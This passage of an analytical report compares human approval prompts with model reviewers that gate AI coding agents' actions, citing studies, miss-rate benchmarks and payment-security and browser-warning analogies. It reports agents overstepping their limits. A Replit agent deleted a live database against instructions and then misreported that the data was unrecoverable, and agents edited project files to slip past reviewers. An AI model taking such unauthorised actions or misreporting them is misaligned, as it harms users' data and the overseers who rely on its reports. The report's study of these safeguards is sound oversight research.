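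They refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked it | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
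| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the testers and the reviewer to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the reviewer were also harder for people to spot.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same. The fall looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also be the ones who click fastest. Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result, because testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their normal work, not understood the command, or not cared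 what happened to a test machine.

That last possibility is the study's main weakness. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so their share of the loss in the earlier inequality was close to zero if a command wiped the files. They would probably have been more careful with their own photographs and code. But people who know somebody is evaluating them may try harder than usual.

Anthropic also paid for the study, sells the product that did well in it, and published the result in the post announcing auto mode as the default. It didn't publish the commands. If the research company reused a handful of them, the 89% may not hold for others. Commands swapped in from outside may also have had little to do with the user's request, and a reviewer that compares the two would catch those more easily.

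Even if working on their own projects had tripled the testers' catch rate to 41%, the reviewer would still have caught more than twice as many dangerous commands. Willison, who documented the case of the wiped Mac, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### What a 97% approval rate means

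Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Giri and Raina found almost the same rate, 97.1%, in a week of Kiro's command-line sessions. Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone can't show that people approve requests without paying attention, because dangerous actions are rare and even a perfectly attentive person would approve most requests. OpenAI's model reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of requests.

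Claude can also ask the user to approve a whole plan before it starts a large task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of single actions, which suggests that people do read and push back when they are given something worth reading.

But people can reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem, and a plan covers many actions. Suppose users object to 3% of actions, at random, and reject any plan that contains one. If each plan covers 16 actions, they will reject about 39% of plans. The same level of scrutiny could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. The trial with swapped commands is much better evidence, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

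### What developers say they do

Public reports of damage give some idea of how prompts fail outside a laboratory. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or that had flaws which could let this happen. They judged that the user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but didn't give the user enough information to make a real decision. (Six reports fall into both groups.)

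The prompts that Zhong and colleagues call uninformative show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. A clearer prompt could help there, but not in the 80 cases where no prompt appeared. We can't tell from the collection how often prompts work, because people don't report deletions they refused.

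Surveys of developers also cover the successes, though they rely on self-reports. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Of these users, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The share was highest for access to the internet and outside services (36%) and lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

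Developers who reviewed an agent's code closely were hardly more careful when approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A team that reviews code well therefore can't assume that it also handles approval prompts well.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

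The 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than the other developers for six of the seven kinds of action. Much of that harm would fall on other people, so this result fits the argument that people take less care when they bear little of the loss. It could also mean that these developers have other protections, such as thorough testing before release.

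For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was "no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

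However, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. If people did this reliably, prompts could work well despite the fatigue, because the most dangerous requests would get the most attention. But Anthropic's testers usually approved a clearly dangerous command. Their indifference to a test environment could explain part of the difference, but people also tend to overstate how careful they are.

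### A trial where people caught more

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) ran an experiment in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised an imaginary assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails and travel. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond the tasks and included posting publicly that the user was away and reading private messages.

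People who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. They faced only 18 prompts, which took a little over two minutes in total, and each prompt described the action in plain language. More than a third of the prompts were for unrequested actions, so saying "no" was a normal part of the task. Some of the unrequested actions were arguably helpful. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they refused 68% of the other six.

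A second group had a model reviewer that ran some actions itself and referred the rest to the person. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and people refused 53.9% of them. People in this group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made them stricter. The small difference in refusal rates between the groups could easily be chance.

In products such as Copilot and Kiro, model reviewers refer uncertain cases to the user. A referral stops a dangerous action only if the user refuses it.

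Yan also let a third group write rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could have blocked whole categories of action, but for 114 of their 140 rules they chose to have the assistant ask each time. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about, so they had the weakest protection of the three groups.

### How auto mode reviews an action

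Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design of the reviewer that replaced most of Claude Code's prompts. A proposed action goes through up to five steps:

1. **Safe tools.** An action that only reads or searches files runs at once, as does one that matches a narrow allow rule.
2. **Project edits.** A change to a file inside the project folder also runs at once. Anthropic reasons that the user can review such changes later and reverse them through the project's saved history.
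3. **Fast filter.** A model looks at everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. It answers only whether to block the action, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Second look.** If the filter objects, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step. It then allows or blocks it.
5. **Fallback.** After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. Repeated blocks bring back a person, or end the session if the agent is running where it can't ask anyone.

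The reviewing model gets the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also found that including more material made the reviewer worse at catching real mistakes. But if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named it, the reviewer has no way to check whether the agent looked up the right job or invented the name.

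Anthropic's first published results came from an early version. The "overeager" actions in the table are those where the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had allowed.

| | Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 by Anthropic's staff | Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | Missed, of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
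| Filter and second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look reduced false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also let through more than twice as many of the overeager actions. Anthropic decided to accept this tradeoff, and a monopolist might have decided the same, since few people would tolerate an agent that blocked one harmless action in 12. But users could hardly notice this tradeoff between friction and safety, because it happened inside the reviewer, whereas they notice at once when a prompt disappears.

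In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, this reviewer would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, whereas the wide gate produced 990 unnecessary prompts. A false alarm from the reviewer also usually makes the agent try again instead of taking up a person's time.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those actions also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

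In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history, even though the two are related. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits. It accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who had been checking every action carefully.

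Anthropic later gave the reviewer more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it on artificial attacks before and after these changes. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks before the changes and 7% after. The attacks were meant to be difficult, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

The best evidence from real use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

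This result is harder to interpret than the trial, because users chose their own mode and may have used auto mode for safer work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If auto mode sessions were more than 2.6 times as likely to be flagged, perhaps because they ran longer, serious harm would be more common per session in auto mode.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

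In the OpenAI snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions described earlier, Auto-review denied 7 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox, and the agent stopped to ask the user only 3 times.

Dangerous actions were too rare in OpenAI's own traffic to measure how often the reviewer caught them, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included sending data to the wrong place, weakening security and doing something irreversible. In a separate test on real requests that users had approved, it allowed 99.1%.

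If the reviewer wrongly denies 0.9% of harmless requests, we would expect about 6 false alarms among the snapshot's 720 requests, so most of the 7 denials could have been mistakes. If all 7 were correct, a catch rate of 90.3% implies that there were between 7 and 8 dangerous requests, and that fewer than one got through on average. Either way, the reviewer would miss fewer than one dangerous request per 10,000 actions.

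That estimate holds only if the synthetic cases were as hard to judge as real ones. It also leaves out any damage from the 9,280 actions that stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer.

### A harder test from outside

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, run in April 2026, soon after auto mode launched. The test set, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests for maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and clearing stored files. Most are deliberately vague, and the items the user wants to remove sit beside similar ones that the agent must leave alone. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up "my stale job for ticket 4812" when somebody else's job has almost the same name.

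The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 run, a miss rate of 81.0%. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, barely more than the 29.7% it completed safely in bypass mode, which has no gate.

The result has two causes. First, 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which skip the reviewer. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project folder, so an agent that couldn't find the command for deleting something sometimes edited the list instead. Second, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. It also blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

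Auto mode removes one of Manual mode's gates altogether for the project edits. That is more dangerous when the edited file controls something live, such as a company's servers, than when it is source code with a saved history. These edits still skipped the reviewer in version 2.1.288, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used in a later comparison of approval systems. That comparison replaced Anthropic's reviewing model with another company's, so it tests auto mode's rules more than the product people buy.

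The makers' tests and AmPermBench used very different actions, and Ji and colleagues stress that their figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

| Test | Who ran it | Version | Dangerous actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | Anthropic | Early auto mode | 52 from its own staff's sessions | 17% |
| Swapped commands | Anthropic | Auto mode by August 2026 | 1,053 shown to testers, all clearly dangerous | 11% |
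| AmPermBench | Ji and colleagues | Auto mode in April 2026 | 142, mostly from vague requests | 81.0% (70.3% of those reviewed) |
| Synthetic overeager actions | OpenAI | Auto-review in April 2026 | Invented cases | 9.7% |

The results are more consistent than they look. Anthropic found that its reviewer usually recognises danger but misjudges whether the user has agreed to it. In almost all AmPermBench cases, the difficulty is judging what the user has agreed to. A reviewer could therefore miss few dangerous actions in everyday use and most of them in AmPermBench.

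AmPermBench covers only four invented kinds of work and one agent model, and the high miss rate is partly due to records that happened to be in editable files. A model classified which actions were dangerous, although it agreed with a human judge in 44 of 50 sampled cases. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since April, so the miss rate may now be lower.

Ji and colleagues also didn't test people on the same actions. Someone who approves every prompt by habit would miss nearly all the dangerous ones. But someone who knows which jobs are theirs might easily catch a mistake that the model reviewer can't detect, because the reviewer doesn't see the list of jobs the agent found.

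### How much more danger would cancel the gain?

A better gate can still lead to more damage if people use it to let agents do much more. The expected damage is the number of dangerous attempts, multiplied by the share that the gate misses and the average loss from each miss. In Anthropic's study, people missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands and the reviewer missed 116. If the average loss stays the same, the number of dangerous attempts would have to rise by a factor of

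910 / 116 ≈ 7.8

to cancel the gain from switching to the reviewer.

The 25% rise in pull requests that Anthropic reports among auto mode users is far below this. If dangerous attempts rose by the same amount, the reviewer would miss 145 where people had missed 910. But a factor of eight is possible. A developer who used to supervise one agent for three hours a day might leave three agents running for eight hours each, which is eight times as many agent hours. The developer would then suffer slightly more total damage than before, though the agents would also do eight times as much work.

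Each missed action may also do more damage. An agent that deletes the wrong files at midnight can keep building on that mistake until someone checks in the morning. If unattended work doubled the average loss, dangerous attempts would only have to rise by a factor of 3.9.

The answer depends even more on how closely people were checking before. The next table shows how much dangerous attempts would have to rise to cancel the gain, for several levels of human attention and two of Anthropic's miss rates.

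| Person approving the actions | Catch rate | If the reviewer misses 11% | If the reviewer misses 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 8.6 times | 5.6 times |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| Participant in Yan's study | 59.6% | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Attentive expert (assumed) | 95% | 0.45 times | 0.29 times |

A number below 1 means that switching to the reviewer does harm even if the agent doesn't attempt more dangerous actions. For example, an expert who catches 95% of dangerous actions misses 5 in 100, while the reviewer misses 11, so dangerous attempts would have to fall by more than half to keep the damage the same.

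The expert's 95% is an assumption, since none of these studies measured experts checking work on their own systems. Few people could stay that attentive through the 720 approvals in OpenAI's snapshot, but someone who approves five changes a day to a hospital's database might. If they did, the reviewer would have to catch at least 95% of the same actions to be as safe.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's miss rate stays the same as agents do more, which is doubtful if most of its misses share a cause. Suppose it misses 5% of dangerous attempts that are clear-cut and 80% of those where the user's consent is ambiguous. If 8% of dangerous attempts are ambiguous, it misses 11% overall, as in Anthropic's study. If longer and vaguer tasks raise the ambiguous share to half, it misses 42.5%, and dangerous attempts would only have to double to cancel the gain over the average tester.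 If all are ambiguous, it misses 80%, which is hardly better than that tester.

Misses that share a cause also come in groups. Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous attempts in one session, and the reviewer misses 11% of such attempts on average. If the misses are independent, the chance that all ten get through is practically zero. But if one misunderstanding about what the user wanted decides all ten, the reviewer lets all ten through 11% of the time. The average number of misses is the same, so the factor of 7.8 doesn't change, but the worst sessions are much worse. Auto mode's fallback to a person wouldn't help, because repeated blocks trigger it and the reviewer wouldn't have blocked anything.

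## What has kept gates in place or brought them back?

Even an effective gate needs protection from cost-cutting. In Europe, for example, shops disliked the gate on online card payments, but the law kept it in place.

### A law that rewards low fraud

When someone pays online with a European card, the bank may ask for two kinds of proof, such as a fingerprint and a registered phone. EU law calls this "strong customer authentication". It works like a confirmation prompt with an identity check, and some customers abandon the payment when they see it.

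In June 2020 the retailers' association EuroCommerce complained of "very high abandonment rates" in tests and cited a consultancy's estimate that shops could lose €90 billion in sales if the rule took effect before the systems worked properly (EUbusiness, *Consumers likely to face payments problems after European Banking Authority decision*, 2020). EMA (2022), an association of electronic money companies, cited a card network's data from the first half of 2021, in which about 22% of card payments in browsers and up to 53% in apps failed at the extra step. Some of those failures were probably fraud attempts, and some customers may have tried again, so the figures probably overstate the lost sales. Both associations also wanted looser rules.

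The law applied from September 2019, but regulators could hold off enforcing it until the end of 2020. It has several exemptions, for instance for small or repeated payments. The most relevant one here lets a payment provider skip authentication on payments it considers low-risk, if its overall fraud rate is low enough. The regulation's annex, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, sets these limits for cards:

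| Largest payment that can skip the check | Highest fraud rate allowed | Fraud allowed per €1 million of payments |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | €1,300 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €600 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €100 |

*Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*, from the British copy of the regulation, sets out the other conditions. The provider must analyse each payment in real time and find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, malware or a strange location. It recalculates its fraud rate over rolling 90-day periods, and auditors check the result. If the rate goes over the limit, the provider must tell the regulator immediately. After two quarters in a row over the limit, it loses the exemption for payments of that size until it has met the limit for a full quarter.

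The fraud rate covers all of a provider's remote card payments, including those it authenticated. Suppose fraud makes up 0.05% of the value of authenticated payments and 0.15% of the rest. A provider that authenticates half of its payments by value has an overall rate of 0.10%, so it can skip the check on payments of up to €100. To get down to 0.06% and qualify for the €250 limit, it would have to authenticate 90% or get better at telling which payments are risky.

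A European payment provider that wants to offer shops a quick checkout first has to keep fraud low, so the pressure to speed up checkout also becomes pressure to catch fraud. By contrast, the American rule on brokers' order checks required a check but didn't tie any reward to how well it worked. European providers also become liable for unauthorised payments if they skip authentication, which raises their share of the losses. Customers still bore 38% of overall card fraud losses in 2024.

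### Did fraud fall?

The European Banking Authority's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021) covers the months when enforcement began. Banks that issue cards reported that fraud fell from 0.12% to 0.06% of the value of online card payments between June 2020 and April 2021. Providers that serve shops reported a fall from 0.17% to 0.10%. The Authority says only that the new checks "may have resulted" in the fall.

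Its caution is justified. In the typical country, 73% of online card payments broke the rule in June 2020 and 60% still did in December, yet by then the card issuers' fraud rate had already fallen from 0.12% to 0.09%. Over the next four months, the share of payments breaking the rule dropped to 11% and the fraud rate fell by the same amount again, to 0.06%. Authentication probably helped, but something else was reducing fraud before most providers complied. The ECB's *Card fraud in Europe declines significantly* (2023) reports that fraud on payments made without the physical card fell 12% in 2021.

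Later figures also suggest that the check works. According to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), card payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of authenticated ones within the European Economic Area (EEA) in 2024. Providers are supposed to skip the check mainly on safer payments, so if authentication did nothing, the unauthenticated payments should have had a lower fraud rate. But the unauthenticated group also includes payments outside the rule, such as those a shop takes later under an earlier agreement. Among bank transfers, authenticated payments had the higher fraud rate, because banks tend to authenticate the riskier ones.

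The low-risk exemption doesn't seem to have increased fraud. Payments that skipped the check on this ground had a fraud rate of 0.10% in early 2022 and 0.08% in late 2024, although providers were using the exemption slightly more. They were about as risky as the average remote card payment, which had a fraud rate of 0.091%. The EBA and ECB instead compare them with the 0.033% rate for all card payments, most of which take place in person. The remote average is still a fairly easy standard to meet, because it includes payments to sellers outside the EEA, where fraud is much more common.

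Authentication is much weaker when a criminal persuades the customer to make the payment. Such deception accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. The customer uses their own phone and fingerprint, so the check confirms their identity but doesn't detect the fraud. Approval prompts for agents have the same weakness if the person answering doesn't recognise the danger.

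### What agents would need

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, recommend relaxing approvals as an agent demonstrates its reliability. The payment rules give an idea of how much work it takes to demonstrate reliability.

Losses can help keep or restore gates only if somebody notices them. Cardholders see fraudulent charges on their statements and have a reason to report them, but an agent's user may not discover a deleted file for months, or may assume they deleted it themselves. Sellers would need logs that link damage to particular actions, and users would need an easy way to report it, perhaps rewarded with compensation.

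Sellers and regulators would also have to agree on what to count. In the difficult cases in agent tests, it's often unclear whether the user consented to an action, and a seller could improve its record by classifying those actions as requested. Payment providers have disagreed about how to calculate fraud rates, even though they are counting euros. In the EBA's *Calculation of fraud rates in relation to Exemption Threshold Values (ETVs)*, someone asks whether a provider may calculate a separate rate for each payment size, and complains of "significant confusion".

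A fraud rate is a sensible basis for an exemption partly because no exempt payment can exceed €500. The damage an agent can do with access to a company's main database has no such limit. One deletion could outweigh the savings from a million harmless actions, and would be hard to predict from even an excellent average record. The exemption would therefore have to cover only actions whose possible loss is limited, such as edits the user can undo or spending below a set amount.

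Rare harm also takes a lot of evidence to rule out. Suppose the limit were one seriously harmful action in 100,000. To be 95% confident of meeting it, a seller would need a record of about 300,000 actions with no seriously harmful ones. A large seller could collect that quickly, but a company whose own agent takes 1,000 actions a day would need ten months. By then it would probably have switched to a new model, which would make the old record less useful.

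### Browser makers and certificate warnings

Browser makers strengthened one gate, the certificate warning, without a law requiring them to. A browser shows this warning when it can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right website. In 2009, Herley judged practically all of these warnings to be false alarms.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often people ignored browsers' SSL warnings. Chrome users clicked through 70% of the warnings and Firefox users 33%. Firefox needed more clicks to continue, but it also remembered the sites a user had approved, so its users saw fewer repeats.

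Google then redesigned Chrome's warning so that a prominent button led "back to safety" and the option to continue was hidden behind a small link marked "Advanced". *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt et al., 2015) reported that nearly 30% more of all users turned back, and the click-through rate fell to about 40%. Users still didn't understand the warning well. The design worked mainly by making the safe choice easier, so it probably also turned away some people who had good reason to continue.

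Browser makers also helped make secure connections cheaper. Website owners used to pay for certificates and often renewed them by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service whose backers include Firefox's maker, Mozilla, began offering free, automated certificates to the public in December 2015. The share of pages that Firefox loaded over a secure connection rose from about 40% that year to about 80% by 2020. From July 2018, Chrome labelled every page loaded without a secure connection "Not secure". Sites can also tell browsers not to let users click through certificate warnings.

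A browser that blocks a site its rivals open risks losing users. Competition didn't undo the blocking, partly because the work fell on website owners, who could fix the problem for every browser at once. Google also had more than half of the browser market, so it could risk going first. Makers of coding agents can copy the idea of making the safe route easy, but none of them has that much power over the software an agent works with.

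In China, a coalition of major developers has voluntarily committed to alerting users to critical operations as they happen, according to Bengio and colleagues. That could reduce each developer's fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. But alerting users is a weaker check than waiting for their approval.

### What changed after Replit and Amazon

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything, but nothing outside the model enforced that instruction, so it wasn't a gate. The agent also said, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored.

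Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from those used by live apps, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. It later released a planning mode, and its documentation described separate databases as the normal setup.

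Both changes seem to have lasted well beyond the bad publicity. The separate databases matter more, because they protect live data even when the user is tired or careless. They also cause little friction, so a competitor would gain little by removing them. The insurers' main remedy for defeated interlocks works in the same way.

Amazon's case is less clear. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025, after deciding to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed human error, saying the engineer involved had broader permissions than intended. It also said the interruption affected one service in one region of China. Amazon later required a colleague's review before engineers could access live systems.

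In March the Financial Times reported on a series of problems at Amazon's online shop and said that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon disputed parts of the report and said that only one of the incidents under review involved AI tools. It's therefore unclear how widely the approval requirement applied or whether it lasted.

Even if Amazon's explanation is correct, a gate was missing, because an agent with too much access needs another check before it deletes a live environment, whoever granted the access. Amazon responded by adding human review of access to live systems, where mistakes can do serious harm. In November it gave Kiro's users a model reviewer that removes many of the approval prompts during ordinary work. An incident can bring back one gate while companies keep removing others.

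We can't infer from either case how often incidents restore gates. Both attracted press attention, which gave the companies a reason to announce a fix. A user who loses an afternoon's work to an agent has much less influence.

### Controls for administrators

A company that buys coding agents for its staff can keep a gate that individual developers would turn off. The company pays wages for the time lost to the gate, but it also bears more of the damage from an agent's mistake than an employee does.

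GitHub lets a company's administrators block "Allow All", Copilot's bypass mode, while keeping the model reviewer available. They can disable the reviewer separately, and they can choose the default mode for new sessions. Developers can still switch to any other mode the company permits. If the default mode is unavailable or forbidden, the session starts with manual approval, so a mistake in the settings leads to more checking.

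Administrators can forbid bypass mode and auto mode in Claude Code too. Anthropic also lets an organisation mark individual tools that connect to outside services as "ask", which prevents automatic approval even in bypass mode. A company could use this to let an agent write code freely but require approval before it messages a customer. Another mode, intended for automated scripts, refuses anything that would normally need a prompt, which suits overnight jobs when nobody is there to answer.

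Turning off a model reviewer isn't necessarily safer, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. A company that distrusts the reviewer would do better to combine manual approval with a narrower sandbox or fewer permissions, so people have fewer prompts to read.

These settings suggest that some buyers want gates, since sellers would otherwise have little reason to build them, but they don't show how many companies use them. Small companies may have nobody to manage the settings, and a freelancer who finds the prompts annoying is usually also the administrator who can turn them off. Whoever manages the settings may also be under pressure to deliver, as in the factories where superiors knew about defeated interlocks.

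### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. The level of oversight should match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it.

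Only one part of the article requires something close to an action gate. When a system identifies a person remotely, for example by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, the ability to intervene may be enough, and a stop button can provide that without anyone having to approve each action.

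High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring, law enforcement and the safety of critical infrastructure, as well as AI used as a safety component in some regulated products. An ordinary coding agent isn't on the list, even if it can delete files, but it could come under the rules if a company used it to rank job applicants.

Article 14 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone that date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 therefore can't explain why any coding agent still had approval prompts in 2026, though some companies may have been preparing for it.

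### Has anyone put a price on a missing gate?

No court or insurer appears to have publicly assigned a monetary cost to a missing approval step in an AI agent. Regulators have fined Knight Capital and Citigroup for inadequate controls on stock trading, but those fines depended on rules that already required the controls.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its chatbot had given wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. The ruling makes it harder for a company to blame its software, but it concerned bad information rather than an action that somebody should have approved.

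European law on defective products is about to cover more of this damage. Under a directive that applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, software makers can be liable for defects in the same way as makers of machines. It covers lost data, unless the data was used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs might have a claim against the seller, while a company that loses its customer database would have to rely on its contract or another law. Courts would still have to decide whether the lack of an approval prompt made the product defective.

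Insurers could act sooner, since they can charge more for an agent without a gate before anyone is harmed. So far, some have avoided the risk instead. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for damage from generative AI to general liability policies. An exclusion raises the policyholder's share of the loss whether or not the agent has a good gate. A few specialist insurers cover AI failures, and at least one, AIUC, bases its cover on an audit of the agent's safeguards. Sellers would have a much clearer reason to keep an approval step if insurers quoted premiums with and without one.

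Methods for pricing agents' failures and deciding who is responsible for them are "still nascent", according to Bengio and colleagues. An insurer needs to know how often an agent causes damage and how much of that damage a gate prevents. A payment-style exemption would need nearly the same figures, so a public record of incidents could support both insurance and the exemption.

### Delays before release

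Developers sometimes delay a whole model, even under heavy competition. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included trouble staying within authorised tasks, which action gates are also meant to catch.

A release check is one decision by a small group of people, and it costs the developer weeks of sales. Users don't have to approve anything, so approval fatigue isn't a problem, and they can't switch the check off. If the check works, the released model's actions are less likely to be dangerous. But the developer decides before knowing which files, accounts and instructions the agent will have. A model that passes can still misinterpret a request to tidy a folder, and by then only a check on the action itself can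 stop it.
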